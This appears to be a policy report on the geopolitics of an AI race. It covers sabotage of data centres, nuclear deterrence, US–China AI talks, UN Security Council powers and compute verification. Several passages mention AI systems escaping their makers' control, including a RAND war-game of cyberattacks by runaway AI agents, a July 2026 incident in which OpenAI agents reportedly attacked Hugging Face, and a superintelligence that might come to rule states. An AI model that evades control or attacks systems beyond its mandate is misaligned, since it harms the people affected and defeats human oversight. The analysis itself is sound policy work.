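Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, but none of the three countries attacked had a nuclear weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered striking China's nuclear sites in the 1960s and held back. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND therefore regard a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed country as rare and dangerous. They also consider that the winner of a race to AGI might attack others to stop them from catching up.

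Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear weapons would do much to discourage a large attack on either country's data centres, but less to deter attacks that are small, ambiguous or hard to trace. He also thinks China might not want to attack. It might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could and put the technology to use faster than they did. China's targets for spreading AI through its economy fit such a plan quite well. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private lab's AGI.

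*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes the danger more seriously and suggests that a desperate rival might think it could keep a war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. China's official promise never to use nuclear weapons first would not rule out a conventional strike. Mueller also accepts that desperation can lead states into disastrous wars, as it did Japan in 1941. A strike on data centres is therefore possible but unlikely as long as leaders believe they can live with losing the race.

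To preserve that belief, Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do in a war. American officials can follow this advice but cannot make the companies follow it, and a company looking for investors has a strong incentive to promise that its product will change the world.

### Can AI undo nuclear deterrence?

How much a rival has to fear depends largely on whether AI could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that it could, by using better sensors to find hidden weapons and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces before a war began. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman observe that China and Russia have reason to take such statements as a threat.

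James Fearon, who made the case for countermeasures in the RAND collection, thinks that nuclear deterrence would survive. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Suppose an attacker could destroy each of 100 launchers with 99% reliability, and that each attempt succeeded or failed independently. The chance of destroying all of them would be:

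0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The attacker would have a 63% chance of missing at least one launcher, and a single launcher might be enough to destroy a city. Even a superintelligence could not be sure of the odds, because it would have no data from real attacks.

The defender could also make the task harder, and Fearon lists many ways to do so.

| What AI might achieve | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
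| Make the oceans transparent | Keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai |
| Track mobile launchers | Use large numbers of decoys |
| Break into the command system | Cut the system off from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |
| Perfect missile defence | Use missiles that change course, nuclear torpedoes or bombs hidden in the attacker's country |

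He draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one.

Some of these countermeasures would make the world more dangerous. A hidden bomb could go off by accident, and nobody can call off a missile that accepts no signals after launch. Fearon concedes that states might restore their deterrents only through a costly and risky arms race. The countermeasures also take time to build, so his case is weaker if AI improves very suddenly.

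It also fits some nuclear powers better than others. Britain has four missile submarines, usually keeps one at sea and has no other way to deliver its own nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to find one submarine and hit the rest in port. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, and the United States, Russia and China have many more weapons in more places. If AI did make submarines easy to find, Britain would probably be the first permanent member to lose confidence in its deterrent.

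If Fearon is right, AGI would give its owner much less power over nuclear states than Aschenbrenner expects. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous even for the United States. Fearon compares an ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AI could still matter a great deal in a conventional fight over territory such as Taiwan, especially if one side could disable the other's communications. Fearon worries more that AGI would help terrorists and small groups build biological or chemical weapons.

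If he is right, there is also less incentive to sabotage. If the chance of a decisive advantage were 5% instead of 50%, the expected gain from attacking the exposed project would fall from 30 to 3, well below the loss of 20 from attacking. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so they could still attack out of mistaken fear.

### Would faster progress be safer?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster advance would shorten this period, if governments could follow it through published test results and the size of training runs.

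She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an opponent might interpret a blockade or new sanctions. If both sides ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She proposes separate national systems with common testing methods, since she thinks no government would accept a system under UN control.

Brundage fears that speed encourages companies to neglect safety. In 2025 he found that labs typically gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, but two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He admits that experience may explain some of the faster testing, but in that case he would expect companies to fix more known faults before release.

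Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She admits that a state might gain an advantage by hiding its progress while others reveal theirs. Governments are now keeping more of their AI work secret. The United States has run classified tests, and China has reportedly limited its researchers' travel. A faster race would give governments less time to find out what their rivals had built. MAIM could increase the secrecy, because a state that fears sabotage has another reason to hide its data centres.

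### Why the reasons to race may be reasons to stop

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the two main assumptions made by advocates of a race should oppose racing. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this.

If superintelligence could cancel out a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and a project of this size is hard to keep secret. If its rivals thought they could win, the race would be close and the United States might lose.

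The argument also covers dangers within the winning country. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. It would also have to improve very fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and Katzke and Futerman think control is most likely to fail during rapid improvement. If control held, the few people who commanded the system would have enormous power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

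They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the difference using invented scores for one of two states, with higher scores being better.

| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The rival races alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives this state one more point whatever the rival does. In the trust dilemma the answer depends on *p*, the chance that the rival will hold back:

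- holding back: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections can therefore change what a state does by giving it a reason to trust the other side. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that arms control can work for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses look so alike and inspectors would see valuable secrets.

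Fearon would reject the first assumption because he does not expect AI to undo nuclear deterrence. If he is right, both the trap and the main military reason to race disappear. The argument also does not cover a government that wants AI mainly for economic growth.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They name three risks of a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. An American effort might spur China on and then fall behind it. A race could also encourage governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter. Such systems may miss things that people understand intuitively, and an enemy might manipulate them. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had disabled some of its forces.

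They add that a superintelligence that escaped control might end up ruling states, including the one that built it. Their case for restraint does not depend on AI actually producing a decisive advantage, because a mistaken fear of defeat can also start a war. Fearon's objection therefore applies less to their case than to Katzke and Futerman's.

### What war games have found

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players run governments and technology companies as AI improves. Races tended to make the game's world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and cybersecurity had a large influence on who led. The findings come from facilitators' observations, and the game's rules determine how AI progresses, so the study is better evidence of how an agreement might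 break down than of how often that would happen.

RAND analysts developed the Day After exercises in the 1990s for nuclear crises, and RAND has since adapted them to AGI. Players deal with a crisis some years in the future, then return to the present and discuss how the government should prepare. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, they act as the president's senior security advisers during cyberattacks on the United States that seem to come from AI agents outside anyone's control. Players struggled to choose a response before they knew who or what was responsible, since retaliation might deter a foreign government but would not deter a runaway program.

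This supports Mueller's concern about attacks that are hard to trace, but it is weak evidence about MAIM, because the scenario concerns a system that has already escaped and the players represent only the US government. A closer test would have one team decide whether to attack a rival's project and another decide whether to back down, with neither team sure how advanced the other's models were.

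## The US–China dialogue and the UN Security Council

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. With such a warning, a government under cyberattack could learn whether the attacker is a hostile state or a program that has escaped its makers' control. The arrangement involves only the two leading competitors, whereas all five permanent members take part in the UN Security Council's debates on AI, which began in 2023.

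### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Under Trump, the two countries took up the subject again as part of their trade negotiations. The two teams discussed AI during economic consultations just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

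After the visit ended on 25 September, the two governments described the result in slightly different words, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place by November. Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet in November. Both confirmed the incident channel.

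The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference could matter in a written agreement, because researchers use the term much more narrowly than Washington does.

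The governments also want different things from the talks. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called them a pathway to global governance of AI, in which Beijing wants the UN to have the central role. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has a narrower list of concerns, including AI agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments face these dangers, so they can discuss them without giving up anything in their competition.

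Bessent has been the main American spokesman on the dialogue, but neither government named a head of delegation in its September announcement. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in the 2025 trade talks, which suggests that he would be Bessent's counterpart. Because the Treasury has this role, the same officials may handle AI safety, tariffs and access to chips, which would make it easier for either side to use one issue as leverage on another.

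### The November meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi urged the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control.

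Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of officials, so the exchange due by November may have taken place as part of the summit, or not at all. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

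The most specific result came from a CNBC television interview. Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made by AI, and he also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version is much weaker because it would let a machine choose targets by itself once a person had ordered the operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

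Human involvement can also mean very little. The Pentagon's figure for Maven in the Iran war, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, averages one target every 2.9 minutes. Unless many people shared the work, they would have had little time to check each strike before approving it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody defines which decisions people must make.

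### What would set off an alert

The incident channel also lacks detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would follow a warning. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds for using it. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital or another incident causing serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command.

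Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The American government still relies largely on voluntary promises. Even an honest company may be slow to understand what has happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the company says it did not realise until 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the American government would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week.

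Crisis communication also requires each government to answer when the other calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two armed forces have agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

### Human control of nuclear launch

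The permanent members have said more about nuclear weapons than about other military uses of AI, but their promises vary in scope.

| Statement | States | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 16 November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
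| Russian nuclear doctrine, revised November 2024 | Russia | The president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The 2022 wording is the broadest because it covers the information a leader acts on. The Biden–Xi understanding would allow an AI system to report an incoming attack, even wrongly, and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. Russia has not joined either statement. Its doctrine describes who has authority in Moscow and contains no promise to other countries about automation. Perimeter, as its builders described it, would still rely on officers to launch the command rockets, possibly after the president had died.

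None of these statements is a treaty, and none provides for inspection. A US defence law of December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but other countries cannot enforce it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

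Wider nuclear diplomacy offers little support. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without an agreed successor (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). All five permanent members had made the same statement in January 2022. The following month, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert.

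These promises are still useful because a president who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to break a public commitment, and officials who objected could cite it. The promises do much less to reassure a rival, because nobody outside a government can see how its command system works, and engineers can change the software without moving any missiles.

### Security Council debates since 2023

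Britain convened the Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the members. The Council debated AI again in December 2024, chaired by the United States, and in September 2025, chaired by South Korea.

On 23 September 2026, the day Xi landed near Washington, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. They warned that AI could endanger everyone, according to the Associated Press. The Council had come to rely mainly on companies for information about a danger those companies were creating. None of these meetings is known to have led to a binding decision.

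| State | In Council debates | More recent position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Warned against using AI to censor or repress people (2023); rejected centralized global control of AI (2025) | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" but has agreed to unspecified guardrails with Xi |
| China | Wanted the UN to coordinate rules (2023) | Still wants a central role for the UN, alongside talks with Washington |
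| Russia | Doubted that the Council was the right place and preferred expert bodies (2023) | Putin expects AI to become a public good that nobody can monopolize |
| Britain | Called for global governance because AI crosses borders (2023) | Burnham wants independent checks on developers, agreed through the G20 |
| France | Wanted AI to serve peace, with ethical limits (2023) | Hosted the 2025 Paris summit, whose declaration China signed and the United States and Britain did not |

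The United States and China, the two states with frontier labs, disagree about whether the UN should set rules for AI. China gives up little by supporting UN rules while it is behind, since a global limit would bind the Americans first. Beijing might find such rules less attractive if a Chinese lab took the lead.

### What the Council could order

The UN Charter gives the Council broad powers and does not define a threat to peace. The Council has used the term for terrorism and even for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, so it could plausibly apply it to an attempt to build superintelligence. It might then proceed as follows:

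1. Nine of the fifteen members vote to put the project on the agenda. This is a procedural vote, so nobody can veto it.
2. The Council finds a threat to peace under Article 39 of the Charter.
3. Under Article 40 it calls for a temporary measure, such as a pause in training.
4. Under Article 41 it orders all countries to stop selling the project chips, cut its communications or freeze its money.
5. If that fails, it authorizes force under Article 42, which could include bombing a data centre.

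Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions. There are precedents for several kinds of order. In 1991 the Council made Iraq accept weapons inspectors. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it required all states to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to license frontier AI training on its territory, which would suit AI because private companies develop it.

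Every step after the first needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States could block action against an American project even if the other fourteen members supported it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The American and Chinese governments could therefore each vote on such measures against their own companies' projects, and could also veto them to protect a data centre in a friendly country.

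A veto can end monitoring as well as prevent it. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The General Assembly can debate a veto and recommend action, but it cannot order sanctions or authorize force. The Council is therefore most useful against a threat that all five permanent members fear, such as an AI project run by terrorists or a system that has escaped everyone's control.

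### Why AI is hard to count

An agreement between governments would avoid the veto, but each side would still need a way to catch the other cheating. That would be harder than under New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines, and building more missiles takes years, whereas an AI model is a file that its owner can copy in hours, and inspectors can't judge its abilities from its size.

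Most proposals therefore count computing power. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required companies to report. Two years is three halvings, so to hold abilities at the original level the cap would have to fall to:

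10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

Negotiators would have to repeatedly agree on reductions like this, based on estimates that each side could dispute. A lab can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem, and a training cap would not cover that.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much stricter agreement in 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips at a monitored site. At 3.5 × 10²¹ operations per chip every 100 days, 16 chips would need nearly five years to reach the limit, so small hidden clusters would not be much use. But GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about twenty times the permitted computing to train, so every frontier lab would have to stop training models like those it sells now.

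Inspectors might not need to see everything. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips periodically store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the runs their owner had declared. If a country used 5% of its chips for a secret run and inspectors checked 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

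1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This works only for chips the inspectors know about, and a government planning to cheat would use smuggled ones. Both countries would also have to trust the hardware that records the fingerprints, and most of today's chips were not designed for this.

### Crisis talks or joint limits

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze. Washington also tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing objected. McGuire still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. An incident channel does not require inspectors, and Triolo thinks it could remain useful during periods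 of tension if both sides can protect sensitive information.

Supporters of limits respond that a warning system would not slow the race. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to ban superintelligence and says the matter cannot wait until 2027, according to VOA. But a ban in one country would not stop a rival's project, and a joint ban would require inspections that neither government has offered.

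McGuire is more persuasive about what the two governments will accept now, but he doesn't show that crisis talks are enough. An alert channel could prevent retaliation for an accident. It would help little if one government correctly believed that the other was about to gain a decisive lead, because there would be no misunderstanding to clear up. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, could be a step towards limits, since governments cannot cap an ability they measure differently.

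Cold War arms control also began with crisis management. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and accepted regular on-site inspections of each other's missile bases only in 1987. If the American lead in AI is only months, Trump and Xi would have far less time to move from a hotline to agreed limits.
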